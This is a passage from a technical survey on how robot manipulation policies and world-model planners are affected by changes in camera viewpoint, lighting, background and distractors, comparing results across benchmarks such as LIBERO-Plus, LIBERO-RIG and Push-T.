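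Every policy here lost the most points to viewpoint changes, though the margin was small for π0-FAST, which lost 19.1 points to viewpoint and 17.8 to background. OpenVLA-OFT lost 37.4 points to viewpoint and only 4.7 to background. The viewpoint changes were also large. They included moving the camera up to twice as far away, moving it 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, and turning it in place by 2 to 10 degrees.

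WorldVLA lost four fifths of its successes when the background changed. The success rate of the original OpenVLA, which OpenVLA-OFT is based on, fell from 76.5% to 4.4% under changed lighting. The table therefore doesn't support a general claim that policies cope with new lighting or textures.

### Newer policies

Wang and colleagues tested six policies, mostly from 2026, on the final LIBERO-Plus set, which includes 1,599 tasks with altered viewpoints, 1,142 with altered lighting and 1,076 with altered backgrounds. They ran each policy three times, with one episode per task in each run. Success rates across the six policies ranged from 93.7% to 98.5% under changed lighting, from 66.6% to 95.8% under changed backgrounds and from 40.2% to 72.7% under changed viewpoints.

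Only three of the six sets of runs met the group's own standard for following the official test procedure, and the group marks the other three as provisional. The three that met it (π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7 and FastWAM) averaged 59.9% under viewpoint changes and 95.3% under lighting changes, so the gap doesn't depend on the provisional runs.

For comparison, the ten policies in the original LIBERO-Plus study averaged 28.5% under viewpoint changes and 61.0% under lighting changes. The two sets of tasks differ because the benchmark's designers filtered the final one, but filtering lowered OpenVLA-OFT's viewpoint score only from 59.7% to 56.4%. On these averages, newer policies have closed most of the lighting gap but less than half of the viewpoint gap.

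The best viewpoint result on the final set is considerably higher. *OA-WAM* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a policy designed for such changes and reports a viewpoint score of 89.9%, averaged over three training runs. The policy scored 96.6% for lighting and 98.4% for background. A policy trained on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations, which all come from one camera position, can therefore be robust to viewpoint changes.

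The lowest background scores among recent policies tend to belong to those that learn to predict future images, such as FastWAM and LingBot-VA. LingBot-VA's published score is 53.1%. Image prediction can't be the whole cause, because InternVLA-A1.5, which Liu and colleagues put in the same family, reached 98.2%. But it may contribute, since a new wall or tabletop changes most of what such a policy learned to predict.

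### Why a moved camera costs so much

A change in lighting alters the brightness and colour of the pixels but leaves the bowl in the same place in the image. The image networks inside large policies were trained on photographs taken in all kinds of light, which helps the policy recognise the bowl under new lighting. A change in viewpoint moves the bowl within the image, which breaks the link between image position and arm motion that the policy learned from its demonstrations.

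Suppose a policy has learned that a bowl at a certain spot in the picture calls for a certain reach. If someone turns the scene camera sideways by an angle $\theta$, an object at distance $d$ from the camera now appears where an object displaced by about

$$d \tan\theta$$

used to appear. With the camera one metre away, a turn of 10 degrees produces an error of about 18 centimetres. The gripper in LIBERO opens to 7.9 centimetres. A policy that relied only on this learned link would close its fingers on air, even if it recognised the bowl perfectly. At 2 degrees the error is 3.5 centimetres, which a robot might survive on an easy grasp.

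Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation for their results but did not test it. LIBERO-RIG provides more direct evidence because Cui and colleagues changed the cameras by measured amounts. In the next table, each figure for an altered condition is an average over five severity levels and four suites, 10,000 episodes in all.

| Policy | Nominal | Scene camera turned | Scene camera moved | Field of view changed | Wrist camera shifted |
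|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 86.7% | 74.2% | 92.9% | 67.4% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.3% | 80.1% | 77.4% | 86.2% | 88.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.6% | 70.1% | 59.0% | 87.4% | 73.0% |
| X-VLA | 97.6% | 32.9% | 29.5% | 65.8% | 82.3% |
| NORA (no wrist camera) | 83.8% | 24.9% | 11.6% | 33.4% | 84.0% |

Moving the scene camera lowered success more than turning it did for all nine policies that Cui and colleagues tested. Pooled over the eight policies that ran on every suite, success was 93.2% in the nominal condition and 44.8% with the camera moved 20 degrees around the workspace, the middle level. One reason may be that a moved camera sees different sides of the objects, some of which may start to hide others, while a camera that turns in place sees the same sides, shifted and tilted in the frame. However, the levels for the two changes are not equivalent, so part of the difference comes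 from the scales.

Because the levels have physical units, we can also measure how far a camera can move before a given policy fails. π0.5 kept at least 80% success up to a 15-degree turn of the scene camera. At that angle, a pure lookup from image position would miss by more than 20 centimetres at one metre, by the arithmetic above. π0.5 must therefore have also used other information, such as the bowl's position relative to the robot's hand in the same image, or the view from the wrist.

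The OA-WAM experiments separate two parts of the viewpoint problem, keeping track of which object is which and estimating where each object is. OA-WAM gives every object a fixed label at the start of the episode and uses this label, instead of the object's current appearance and position, to find it in later images. A version with the same components but without this lookup method scored 76.6% under changed viewpoints, against 89.9% for the full policy. Fixed labels do not correct the position estimates, which OA-WAM makes from the external camera's image on the assumption that the camera is in its usual place. When Liu and colleagues corrected these estimates using the wrist camera, success in simulation rose further, to 92.6%.

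OA-WAM showed the same weakness on a real robot, a pair of small PiPER arms, with 20 trials per task. Moving the external camera reduced its successes from 19 to 15 on a task of placing a cup on a tray, and from 20 to 14 on a task of choosing among three identical cups by position. The second task depends more on knowing exactly where things are, so the geometric account predicts a larger loss there, but with 20 trials the two-success difference between the losses could easily be chance.

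### What the wrist camera contributes

A wrist camera moves with the robot's hand, so moving the scene camera doesn't change the wrist view, which still shows where a bowl is relative to the fingers. A policy can therefore start badly because of a misleading scene view and still correct itself as the hand gets close to the bowl.

Two versions of OpenVLA-OFT in the LIBERO-Plus table provide a nearly controlled test of the wrist camera's effect. Removing the camera lowered the viewpoint score from 59.7% to 16.8% and the lighting score from 85.8% to 68.2%, and left the background score unchanged. The version without the wrist camera was trained separately, which could account for some of this. A third version, trained jointly on all four suites with both cameras, scored 57.9% for viewpoint, 91.6% for lighting and 83.6% for background. Retraining alone evidently changed the background score by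 about nine points but the viewpoint score by only two, so the 43-point loss in viewpoint almost certainly comes from the missing camera.

*LIBERO-Plus* replaced the scene camera's picture with a black frame and kept the wrist camera. Three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes. With both pictures black, success fell to nearly zero. Success with the wrist camera alone is plausible in LIBERO because objects start in nearly the same places each time, so a policy can begin its usual reach almost blind and use the wrist camera for the last few centimetres.

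The LIBERO-Plus team concludes that the wrist camera also explains why lighting changes lower performance so little, since its close-up view stays relatively stable when the light changes. The blackout test shows that the wrist image is useful when the scene image is missing, but it doesn't quite establish this conclusion, because the simulated lamps also light what the wrist camera sees and nobody measured how much its image changed. The comparison between the two versions of OpenVLA-OFT is better evidence, with the wrist camera accounting for about 18 points.

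Having a wrist camera isn't enough either. π0 has one and scored 15.8% under LIBERO-Plus's viewpoint changes, lower than any of the three policies that received no scene picture. A misleading picture can be worse than a black one if the policy keeps relying on it. The benefit of the second view also depends on the rest of the design. Training and testing OA-WAM with only the external camera lowered its viewpoint score by 13.5 points, but the same change lowered the score of the version without fixed object labels by only 3.0 points.

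Relying on the wrist camera creates its own weakness, because that camera can move too. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) tested this in a realistic simulator with policies trained only on recordings of real robots. They randomly shifted and rotated each camera in two simple tasks with a banana and a bowl, for ten episodes each. π0.5 succeeded 85% of the time with the external camera moved and 60% with the wrist camera moved. The figures were 45% and 25% for π0-FAST, and 50% and 10% for π0.

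Yang and colleagues then estimated how camera displacements were distributed among the successful episodes. If displacement made no difference, successes would be spread evenly over the tested range. Successes with the wrist camera were concentrated near zero displacement, while those with the external camera were spread much more evenly.

LIBERO-RIG's results for π0.5 are similar. Of the camera changes, π0.5 did worst with a shifted wrist camera. It kept 80% success only up to a 4-degree twist combined with a 10-millimetre slide of that camera, but up to a 15-degree turn of the scene camera. X-VLA shows the opposite pattern, with 82.3% success for a shifted wrist camera and about 30% for a turned or moved scene camera. "Viewpoint" therefore covers at least two vulnerabilities, and a policy can have either one without the other.

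### Lighting and texture

In the RoboLab tests, π0.5 succeeded in 90% to 100% of episodes under coloured light, strong shadows, dim light and overexposure. It succeeded in 85.0% with new backgrounds and 87.5% with new table textures. Yang and colleagues conclude that the policies were robust to lighting and that textures had minimal impact. Their conclusion is fair for π0.5, but π0's success rate ranged from 0% with shadows or overexposure to 70% in dim light. They give no nominal success rate for the two tasks used in these tests, so the size of any loss is unknown. π0 succeeded in only 5.0% of episodes over RoboLab's full set of 120 unaltered tasks, so its failures under strong shadows may have had little to do with the lighting.

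On RoboPRO, the two-armed household benchmark, Li and colleagues applied lighting changes, slight blur and small random image shifts to 12 tasks of medium difficulty, and the average success of each of three policies rose by 3 or 4 points. They attribute part of one of these gains to chance, and it would be odd to conclude that blur helps. New surface materials, furniture textures and unfamiliar objects, which they averaged together, changed success by at most one point. None of these tests involved a real change of viewpoint, and shifting the image by up to five pixels is a very mild substitute. Li and colleagues conclude that policies are more sensitive to the wording of an instruction than to visual changes, but this holds only for the visual changes they tested.

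A less comfortable result comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*. They ran seven policies under 22 kinds of disturbance at three severity levels, with 200 episodes per level, and reported the share of nominal success that each policy kept:

$$RR = \frac{SR_{\text{altered}}}{SR_{\text{nominal}}}.$$

π0.5 kept 76.8% of its success under changed brightness and the same share under changed shadows. From a nominal rate of 97.0%, that is an actual success rate of about 74.5%, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 96.8% for π0.5 under LIBERO-Plus's lighting changes.

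The order of the disturbances in LIBERO-MOR appears more reliable than the size of the losses. Even the least harmful of the 22, extra objects in the scene, reduced the policies' success by more than a fifth on average. The policy TBD-VLA kept about 68% of its success at all three levels of motion blur, although the smear grew from 5 pixels to 15. If blur caused that loss, the mild level should have reduced success less than the severe one. Something common to all the altered runs may be lowering success. One possible cause is the 220-step limit that Chen and colleagues set for every task, including the long ones, since a policy slowed slightly by a change in the picture could run out of time. But the same limit applied to the nominal runs, and the published results don't show whether it contributed to the losses.

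The most damaging disturbance in LIBERO-MOR was a patch covering part of the image, which did more harm than changes in lighting or viewpoint. With patches covering 10%, 20% or 40% of the image, the policies kept 32.7% of their success on average. A patch can hide information that the task requires, so the larger ones may not count as nuisance changes.

### Distractors

The drop in success caused by distractors depends on where they are, what they look like and whether the training data contained any. RoboPRO puts its distractors in the arm's way, so its results combine the effect of a busier image with the effect of having to avoid obstacles. Over 80 tasks, with 20 clean and 20 cluttered episodes each, clutter lowered the success rate of π0.5 from 70% to 61%, X-VLA from 50% to 40% and π0 from 60% to 47%. Most of the drop had already occurred with six distractors, the smallest number tested,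 and adding up to nine more changed little.

Success rates understate the effect of clutter. Li and colleagues also recorded collisions, counting an episode as having one if the robot pressed hard on the furniture, noticeably tilted an object it should not have touched, or moved such an object more than a centimetre. π0.5 collided in 12% of clean episodes and 32% of cluttered ones. Counting only collision-free episodes as successes would lower its success rate in clutter from 61% to 48%.

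Training data made far more difference than the choice of policy. The policies above had learned from equal numbers of clean and cluttered demonstrations. Li and colleagues retrained π0.5 on subsets of equal size and tested each version on 12 tasks:

| Demonstrations used to train π0.5 | Clean scenes | Cluttered scenes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 71.2% | 23.8% | 47.4 points |
| Half clean, half cluttered | 77.9% | 50.2% | 27.7 points |
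| Cluttered only | 66.7% | 55.4% | 11.3 points |

One could report any of these losses as the effect of clutter on π0.5. The version with the smallest loss also does worst in clean scenes, so the loss alone is a poor guide to choosing a version.

A distractor's resemblance to the target also matters. In the cup-and-tray task on the PiPER arms, Liu and colleagues added a cup that looked like the requested one. OA-WAM succeeded in 19 of 20 trials both with and without the extra cup, while Fast-WAM, trained on the same demonstrations, dropped from 17 successes to 9. Tests that use only clutter unlike the target can't reveal this kind of confusion.

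### Why the rankings disagree

π0.5 has been through enough of these tests to show how far the results for one policy can diverge. The table includes the LIBERO-Pro2.0 results on the Goal suite for comparison.

| Test | Nominal | Viewpoint (scene camera) | Lighting | Background or texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus tasks, Wang and colleagues | 96.5% | 70.6% | 96.8% | 95.8% |
| LIBERO-RIG, Cui and colleagues | 96.9% | 86.7% turned, 74.2% moved | Not tested | Not tested |
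| LIBERO-Pro2.0, Goal suite | Above 93% over all suites | 0.0% | Not shown | 98.3% |
| LIBERO-MOR, Chen and colleagues | 97.0% | Not shown | 74.5% | Not tested |
| RoboLab, Yang and colleagues | Not reported | 85.0% | 90% to 100% | 85.0% to 87.5% |
| RoboPRO, Li and colleagues, 12 tasks | 65% | Not tested | 69%, pooled with blur and image shift | 65%, pooled with unfamiliar objects |

The viewpoint column runs from 0% to 87%. All these tests change the scene camera, and most of the spread probably reflects how far it moved. Severity levels have no common unit across classes, so the choice of ranges partly determines which class comes out worst. In LIBERO-MOR, for example, π0.5 kept 67.0% of its success under mild motion blur, 35.6% under medium blur and 0.5% under strong blur, for an average of 34.4%. If only mild blur had been tested, the measured loss would have been about half as large.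 For this reason, Cui and colleagues warn against comparing tolerances between different kinds of change and recommend comparing policies within one kind.

Differences in severity can't explain why scores disagree within the same benchmark. For Fast-WAM on LIBERO-Plus, Liu and colleagues quote a published viewpoint score of 16.4%, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 44.7%. The corresponding lighting scores are 78.2% and 94.2%. Tests of the same named policy can differ in its weights, its image processing or the software that connects it to the simulator, and any of these could be responsible. Results for π0.5 are more consistent, with three measurements of its viewpoint score on LIBERO-Plus between 70.6% and 77.2%.

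The results also depend on when the policies were developed. Those in the Colosseum tests were smaller, and several of the early VLAs had only a scene camera. For such policies, changes in lighting and texture could be as damaging as any other change, and viewpoint stood out only when the camera moved a long way. As image networks improved and wrist cameras became common, the losses from changed appearance shrank faster than the losses from changed geometry, so viewpoint now ranks as the most damaging change in most comparisons that include a substantial camera change.

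### Does a small drop show understanding?

A high score with distractors does not by itself show that a policy can identify its target. *LIBERO-Plus* tested this by splitting its object-layout class into two parts, one that added unfamiliar objects to the scene and one that moved or turned the target object. For π0, π0-FAST, UniVLA, WorldVLA and one further policy, the added objects made only a marginal difference, but success dropped sharply when the target moved. UniVLA's score fell from a nominal 95.2% to 34.3% for the whole class, so nearly all of that loss must have come from moved targets.

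Even a policy that has only memorised where the target usually is will ignore distractors, but it won't follow the target to a new position. LIBERO-Plus concludes that the policies had learned positions rather than objects.

That conclusion is slightly premature. Moving the target also changes the motion required, so a policy might recognise the bowl in its new place and still fail because it was not trained on the reach. Tests that change the instruction avoid this problem, because the scene stays the same and the robot has already learned to pick up every object in it. When LIBERO-Plus asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell to nearly zero, and the robot generally fetched the object it had fetched in training. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite with no instruction as with the correct one. The memorisation account therefore fits these policies better.

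Newer policies are better at following changed instructions, though high scores under appearance changes still don't guarantee it. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with 500 rewritten instructions on the Object suite. Cosmos Policy, which had the best lighting score in Wang and colleagues' tests (98.5%), put the newly requested object in the basket in 53.4% of trials and only the original object in 30.6%. OA-WAM put the new object in the basket in 77.4% of trials and only the original in 11.3%.

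In RoboLab, π0.5 succeeded in 95% of episodes when Yang and colleagues scattered the objects up to 20 centimetres from their usual places, and in 62.5% when they scattered them up to 30 centimetres. A policy that relied on memorised positions would have failed this test. π0.5 had learned from recordings made in many real settings, where no single position would have worked. Its 85% with new backgrounds is therefore better evidence of object recognition than the higher 92.4% that OpenVLA-OFT scored on LIBERO-Plus.

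## How much does each class of change cost planners that search with a learned world model?

Planners that search with a world model can be very sensitive to the background. On Push-T, Maes and colleagues measured 50.8% success for LeWM in the original colours, 12% with a recoloured pusher and 6% with a recoloured canvas. Many policies lose only a few points to a new background. These results are hard to compare directly, partly because of how Maes and colleagues chose their starts and goals, but other groups have also found large losses. Much less evidence exists on how lighting and viewpoint affect planners of this kind.

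### How the search works

As in DINO-WM, described earlier, an image network (the encoder) turns the current and goal images into features. The planner first draws a few hundred candidate action sequences at random. For each one, the predictor starts from the current features, computes the features that would follow the first action, feeds that result back in to get the features after the second, and continues to the end of the sequence. The planner then measures the squared distance between the predicted final features and the goal features. It keeps the candidates with the smallest distances, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats. This procedure is called the cross-entropy method. In the Push-T tests by Maes and colleagues, each round had 300 candidates, of which the planner kept 30. With 30 rounds, one plan required predicting the results of 9,000 action sequences.

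The machine then carries out all or part of the resulting plan, takes a new picture and plans again. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) executes only the first action before replanning. Maes and colleagues execute all 25 time steps of the plan. Their episodes last at most 50 steps, so the machine plans from at most two pictures per episode.

DINO-WM keeps one feature vector per image patch, while LeWM and PLDM (Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model) compress the whole image into a single vector. Both train their encoders from scratch, together with the predictor, on recordings of the task.

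A nuisance change can disrupt this search through the current image, the goal image or the predictor. If the change distorts the features of the current image, every predicted future starts from the wrong state. If the goal image was taken before the change, its features describe a scene that the robot can no longer produce. Even when both images were taken after the change, the predictor receives features unlike those in its training, so it may mispredict what an action does. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) argues that planning with a world model is structurally more fragile under such changes than using a policy, because each prediction feeds the next and errors can grow along the sequence.

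### When a new background changes the plan

Suppose the encoder describes a scene by two numbers, the block's position along a line and the canvas colour, with 0 for white. The goal image shows the block at 10 on a white canvas, so $z_g = (10, 0)$. Candidate A would leave the block at 9, and candidate B would leave it at 7. Their costs are $(9-10)^2 = 1$ and $(7-10)^2 = 9$, so the planner correctly chooses A.

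Now suppose someone repaints the canvas in a colour that the encoder records as 4, and nobody retakes the goal image. Both predicted ends include the new colour, so both costs rise by $4^2 = 16$, to 17 and 25. The planner can no longer find a plan with a low cost, but it still chooses A because it only compares the candidates' costs.

The result is different if the encoder doesn't keep colour and position apart. Suppose the new colour also makes it report the block 3 units too far along. The predicted ends are now $(12, 4)$ and $(10, 4)$, with costs of 20 and 16, and the planner chooses B. More generally, if a change adds the same vector $\delta$ to every predicted end $\hat z_i$, the cost of candidate $i$ becomes

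$$C_i' = C_i + 2\,\delta \cdot (\hat z_i - z_g) + \lVert \delta \rVert^2.$$

The last term is the same for every candidate, so it cannot affect the choice. The middle term depends on where the candidate ends. It cancels when comparing A and B only if $\delta$ is perpendicular to $\hat z_A - \hat z_B$, as it was when the change affected only colour.

Retaking the goal image on the new canvas adds $\delta$ to $z_g$ as well, which brings the costs back to 1 and 9. But this doesn't help if the error is in the predictor. Suppose the encoder encodes both new images perfectly and the block starts at 5, but on the unfamiliar canvas the predictor doubles the distance that each push moves the block. It now predicts that A will leave the block at 13 and B will leave it at 9, so the planner chooses B.

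| Situation | Cost of A | Cost of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| White canvas | 1 | 9 | A |
| New canvas changes the colour number only, old goal image | 17 | 25 | A |
| New canvas also shifts the position number, old goal image | 20 | 16 | B |
| Same shift, goal image retaken | 1 | 9 | A |
| Both images read correctly, predictor doubles each push | 9 | 1 | B |

### Push-T with one thing changed at a time

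The table shows some of the changes that Maes and colleagues tested. The anchor is a green T painted on the canvas. It doesn't mark the goal and plays no part in the task.

| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Colour of the canvas | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Colour of the pusher | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of the anchor | 14% | 10% | 20% |
| Colour of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
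| Velocity of the pusher | 16% | 16% | 14% |
| Shape of the pusher | 26% | 52% | 18% |

The table uses starts and goals from random actions, and its rates are low even without any change, compared with 92% to 94% for expert starts and goals. Because the models learned from expert demonstrations, the table involves a distribution shift even before any colour changes. It therefore doesn't show how far LeWM's rate would fall from 94% if only the canvas changed.

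The paper gives 50 episodes for the expert tests and 256 per setting for a separate analysis of prediction error, but no number for this table. Every altered entry is a multiple of 2%, which is consistent with 50 episodes. A rate of 50.8% is impossible with 50 episodes but matches 130 successes out of 256. If the altered entries do come from 50 episodes each, LeWM's 12% and 6% represent six and three successes.

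DINO-WM appears to be the least sensitive to colour, but its success rate was only 20% before any colour change. Recolouring the pusher lowered it to 18%, a difference of one episode in 50.

The size of the drops also calls for caution because LeWM's success rate fell to between 6% and 32% under all 13 changes that Maes and colleagues tested, including a change in the pusher's velocity, which introduces no new colour. LeWM may be fragile in every respect, or the altered runs may differ from the unaltered one in some other way, such as the trajectories used. The comparison among colours doesn't depend on the unaltered run. Assuming 50 episodes per entry, the three models together succeeded in 11 of 150 episodes with a new canvas colour, 19 with a new pusher colour, 22 with a new anchor colour and 29 with a new block colour.

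Maes and colleagues also varied the canvas colour continuously for LeWM. Success stayed high near the original white and for shades of green, but collapsed for strong reds, blues and purples. They suggest that LeWM tolerates green because the anchor is green, and that it relies on particular contrasts between objects and background. This fits the case in the worked example where colour and position are mixed, because an encoder that locates the block by its contrast with a white canvas may get its position wrong on a red one.

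The distractors were solid squares pasted onto the camera image. A few squares had little effect on success, but success fell quickly as the number rose. The squares land at random positions and can cover the block or the pusher, so some of the drop may come from hiding these objects.

### Prediction error says little about success

Maes and colleagues tested whether LeWM and PLDM had larger prediction errors on failed plans than on successful ones, as one might expect if a changed scene harms the predictor. They used expert trajectories from the training set, held-out expert trajectories, random trajectories, and random trajectories with every factor changed at once. Average error rose as the settings became less familiar, but within each setting, the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped.

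Maes and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs, rather than the size of the prediction error, are the main cause of failure. But an unfamiliar input must still cause failure by affecting the encoder, the predictor or the cost function. The worked example suggests a more specific explanation, that the size of an error matters less than whether it changes the order of the candidates. The planner still chooses A when the predictor gets the colour number wrong by 4 for every candidate, which is a squared error of 16. It chooses B when the predictor doubles each push, although the squared error for candidate A is also 16.

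A perfect predictor doesn't guarantee success either. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) replaced the learned predictor with the simulator itself on 16 simulated manipulation tasks and let the planner look five steps ahead. The planner succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away, but 41% of the time when it was twenty steps away, although the scene looked the same throughout. It failed because its objective rewards getting closer to the target, while a task may first require the gripper to move away. The Push-T tests avoid this problem because the planner looks 25 steps ahead and the goal is 25 steps away.

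### Discarding features that don't affect motion

Toso and colleagues designed JEPA-Bisim to make DINO-WM less sensitive to backgrounds. They add a second encoder that compresses each patch from 384 numbers to 32, and train it on the principle that two states should have similar codes if they lead to similar futures. For codes $w$ and $w'$ of two recorded states, with actions $a$ and $a'$, the training loss is

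$$\bigl(\lVert w - w' \rVert - \gamma\,\lVert T(w,a) - T(w',a') \rVert\bigr)^2,$$

where $T$ is the predictor and $\gamma$ is a constant below 1. A different wall colour has no effect on how anything moves, so ideally it should have no effect on the code.

An encoder could satisfy this loss by giving every state the same code. To prevent that, Toso and colleagues require the codes to vary. They exempt the direction in which the features vary most, because in DINOv2 that direction mainly encodes background and layout. This exemption may be responsible for much of the robustness, since JEPA-Bisim trained without altered backgrounds and the loss therefore never compared the same state on two backgrounds.

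They tested the method on Push-T and on PointMaze, where the planner steers a ball through a maze. Each condition used 50 start-goal pairs. The table gives success rates calculated from the relative losses they reported. The middle PointMaze column shows results for DINO-WM trained with altered backgrounds in 40% of its data.

| Condition | PointMaze, DINO-WM | PointMaze, DINO-WM with varied training | PointMaze, JEPA-Bisim | Push-T, DINO-WM | Push-T, JEPA-Bisim |
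|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 80% | 82% | 78% | 48% | 36% |
| Slight colour change | 72% | 82% | 80% | 38% | 36% |
| Colour gradient | 60% | 82% | 76% | 38% | 36% |
| Large colour change | 56% | 68% | 86% | 14% | 32% |
| Large colour gradient | 48% | 64% | 78% | 24% | 32% |
| Moving distractors | 78% | 82% | 82% | 12% | 30% |

On PointMaze, the method loses almost no performance under any change, though it succeeds in one fewer episode out of 50 in the nominal condition. Training on varied data is much simpler and also works well, but it protected less against the large changes. Toso and colleagues note that the large gradient lay outside the backgrounds they had trained on.

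On Push-T, JEPA-Bisim's nominal success rate is 12 points lower than DINO-WM's, and DINO-WM is still slightly ahead under the two milder background changes. JEPA-Bisim is the better choice only when the change is large or the distractors move. Both planners trained on just 1,000 of the 18,500 samples in the full data set. DINO-WM reaches about 90% success when it trains on all 18,500, but it is unclear whether JEPA-Bisim could match that or would still have an advantage on new backgrounds.

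The method's results also depend on the encoder. When Toso and colleagues trained an encoder from scratch instead of using DINOv2, PointMaze success fell from 68% in the nominal condition to 26% under the large colour change. With SimDINOv2, a variant of DINOv2, no change lowered the planner's success rate much, but it succeeded in only 40% of nominal episodes.

The search settings can matter as much as the features. Planning ten steps ahead instead of five raised JEPA-Bisim's success on PointMaze to 88% in the nominal condition and under the two milder background changes. A robustness comparison should therefore give both planners the same planning horizon.

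### Giving each object its own features

Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, tested a planner that divides the scene into objects. Its encoder groups DINO features into a few vectors called slots. On Push-T, ideally, the pusher, the block, the anchor and the background each have one. The cost is the average squared distance between predicted slots and goal slots:

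$$J = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \hat z_k - z_{k,g} \rVert^2.$$

In principle, this should make a new canvas colour harmless, as in the harmless case of the worked example, because the colour would affect only the background slot, and that slot would add the same amount to every candidate's cost.

The planner succeeds more often when its encoder separates objects better. With the better encoder, it succeeded in 84.7% of nominal Push-T episodes, averaged over three random seeds. With an older slot encoder that splits objects and mixes them with the background, it succeeded in 74.7%. Across training checkpoints of the better encoder, the correlation between a standard measure of object separation and planning success was 0.96.

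When Nazirjonov and colleagues recoloured the objects in Push-T, the slot planner kept the highest success rate, DINO-WM's fell moderately and LeWM's collapsed. A new background colour was difficult for all three, especially LeWM. The slots evidently didn't isolate the background as intended, possibly because the encoder was trained on a white canvas and divides the scene differently on a red one. That would introduce errors into the slots for the block and pusher. All three planners also failed when the pusher or block changed shape, but this is a behavioural change because it affects how the two make contact.

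The study's second task, in which a simulated arm moves a cube, included changes in lighting and viewpoint. The lighting changes roughly halved the light intensity or raised it by more than half, and the viewpoint change turned the camera by 5 degrees. The slot planner and DINO-WM stayed close to their normal success rates under every change. LeWM's success rate fell almost to that of random actions when the floor colour or the camera angle changed.

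These results are encouraging for planners with pretrained features, but the test was easy. Random actions succeed in 48% of episodes on this task, because success depends only on where the cube ends up. The slot planner's nominal rate was 72.7%, so it would have lost only about 25 points even if it had become no better than random. A 5-degree turn is also small compared with the viewpoint changes that seriously hurt most policies.

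### Encoders trained to predict video

Another approach is to choose an encoder whose training favours useful features over surface detail. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) compared four frozen video encoders, using the same predictor design and the same search with each. V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1 learned by predicting the features of hidden parts of a video, VideoMAEv2 by reconstructing hidden pixels, and VideoPrism partly by matching videos to text. A simulated robot had to open a drawer and close a door, with 60 episodes per condition.

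| Encoder | Clean images | Pixel noise | Snow | Missing patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 98.3% | 41.7% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 96.7% | 18.3% | 26.7% | 21.7% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 35.0% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| VideoPrism | 31.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 16.7% |

V-JEPA 2.1 is clearly the best of the four, but it still loses about half of its successes. The averages also combine tasks with very different results. Under snow, V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded in 28 of 60 episodes, all of them attempts to close the door, and it never opened the drawer. Grasping a handle requires a more precise estimate of its position than pushing a door does.

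To check whether the predictor contributed, Alrasheed and colleagues replaced it with an untrained one. Success at closing the door in snow fell from 28 of 30 episodes to none. On clean images, however, V-JEPA 2 closed the door in 27 of 30 episodes with an untrained predictor and in 28 with a trained one, so a planner can evidently pass that test without predicting anything useful.

The same work gives another reason not to judge an encoder by how little its features change. When half of the small blocks that make up a video were blanked out, VideoPrism's features stayed more than 98% similar to the originals but lost the distinctions the task required, so a classifier using them identified only 2.7% of actions correctly. V-JEPA 2.1's features changed more, but a classifier using them reached 46.1% accuracy.

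These planning results have limited bearing on ordinary changes of scene, because pixel noise, snow and missing patches are image corruptions and the experiment included no repainted table or moved camera. The planner also received intermediate goal images from an expert's run, which help much more than a single image of the final state.

### Why the background matters more here than for many policies

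Differences in training data probably explain much of the gap. The large policies in the previous section start from image networks trained on varied photographs, whereas LeWM's encoder was trained only on recordings of the task. In the tests by Nazirjonov and colleagues, both planners with pretrained features were far more robust than LeWM. Training on varied backgrounds also cut DINO-WM's average drop in success on PointMaze from 21.5% to 7.8% of its nominal level.

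Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because DINO-WM has a pretrained encoder and still lost 40% of its nominal success under the large gradient on PointMaze. The training objective may matter too. Imitation training penalises a policy only for wrong actions, so the policy can learn to ignore the wall, whereas world-model training penalises wrong predictions of any feature, relevant or not. Toso and colleagues point out that a static background is especially easy to predict, which can encourage an encoder to represent it. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (Fu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about ready-made features, which include textures, lighting and background details that don't affect control.

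The planning objective gives the background further weight. DINO-WM averages the squared distance between predicted and goal features over 196 patches. If the block and pusher cover 20 of them, the other 176 contain only background. These patches are harmless as long as the predictor leaves them unchanged. But if an unfamiliar colour makes it predict small changes there that depend on the action, those changes can together outweigh the differences in the few patches that show the block.

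Compounding errors, which Park and colleagues emphasise, are a less well-supported explanation of the gap. Park and colleagues compared policies and world-model systems under seven types of visual distraction, and all the systems learned from rewards instead of goal images. DrQ-v2, a policy without a world model, averaged 626 on a set of movement tasks, and TD-MPC2, which searches with a world model, averaged 599. On manipulation tasks they scored 41.0 and 40.2. The training method made much more difference. VIGOR raised TD-MPC2's scores to 778 and 132 by training it to make the same predictions from altered and nearly unaltered images. If search were the main problem, one would expect a wider gap between DrQ-v2 and TD-MPC2, though these scores don't show how much each system lost from its own nominal level.

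The scenes also differ. A Push-T canvas fills most of the image, and no wrist camera provides a second view. A fairer comparison would test a policy and a search planner with the same encoder on the same altered canvases. Maes and colleagues' platform has most of what this requires, including an imitation policy that uses DINOv2 features and succeeds in 75% of nominal Push-T episodes, but their table of altered conditions covers only the three world models.

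## How are driving and navigation planners tested under changed weather, light and cameras?

Driving tests measure how much of the route the car completes, how often it collides and which traffic rules it breaks, as well as whether it succeeds. A yes-or-no success test is mostly enough when a robot puts a bowl on a plate, but a car can reach its destination after running a red light and clipping a barrier, or avoid every collision by staying still.

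### Scoring a drive

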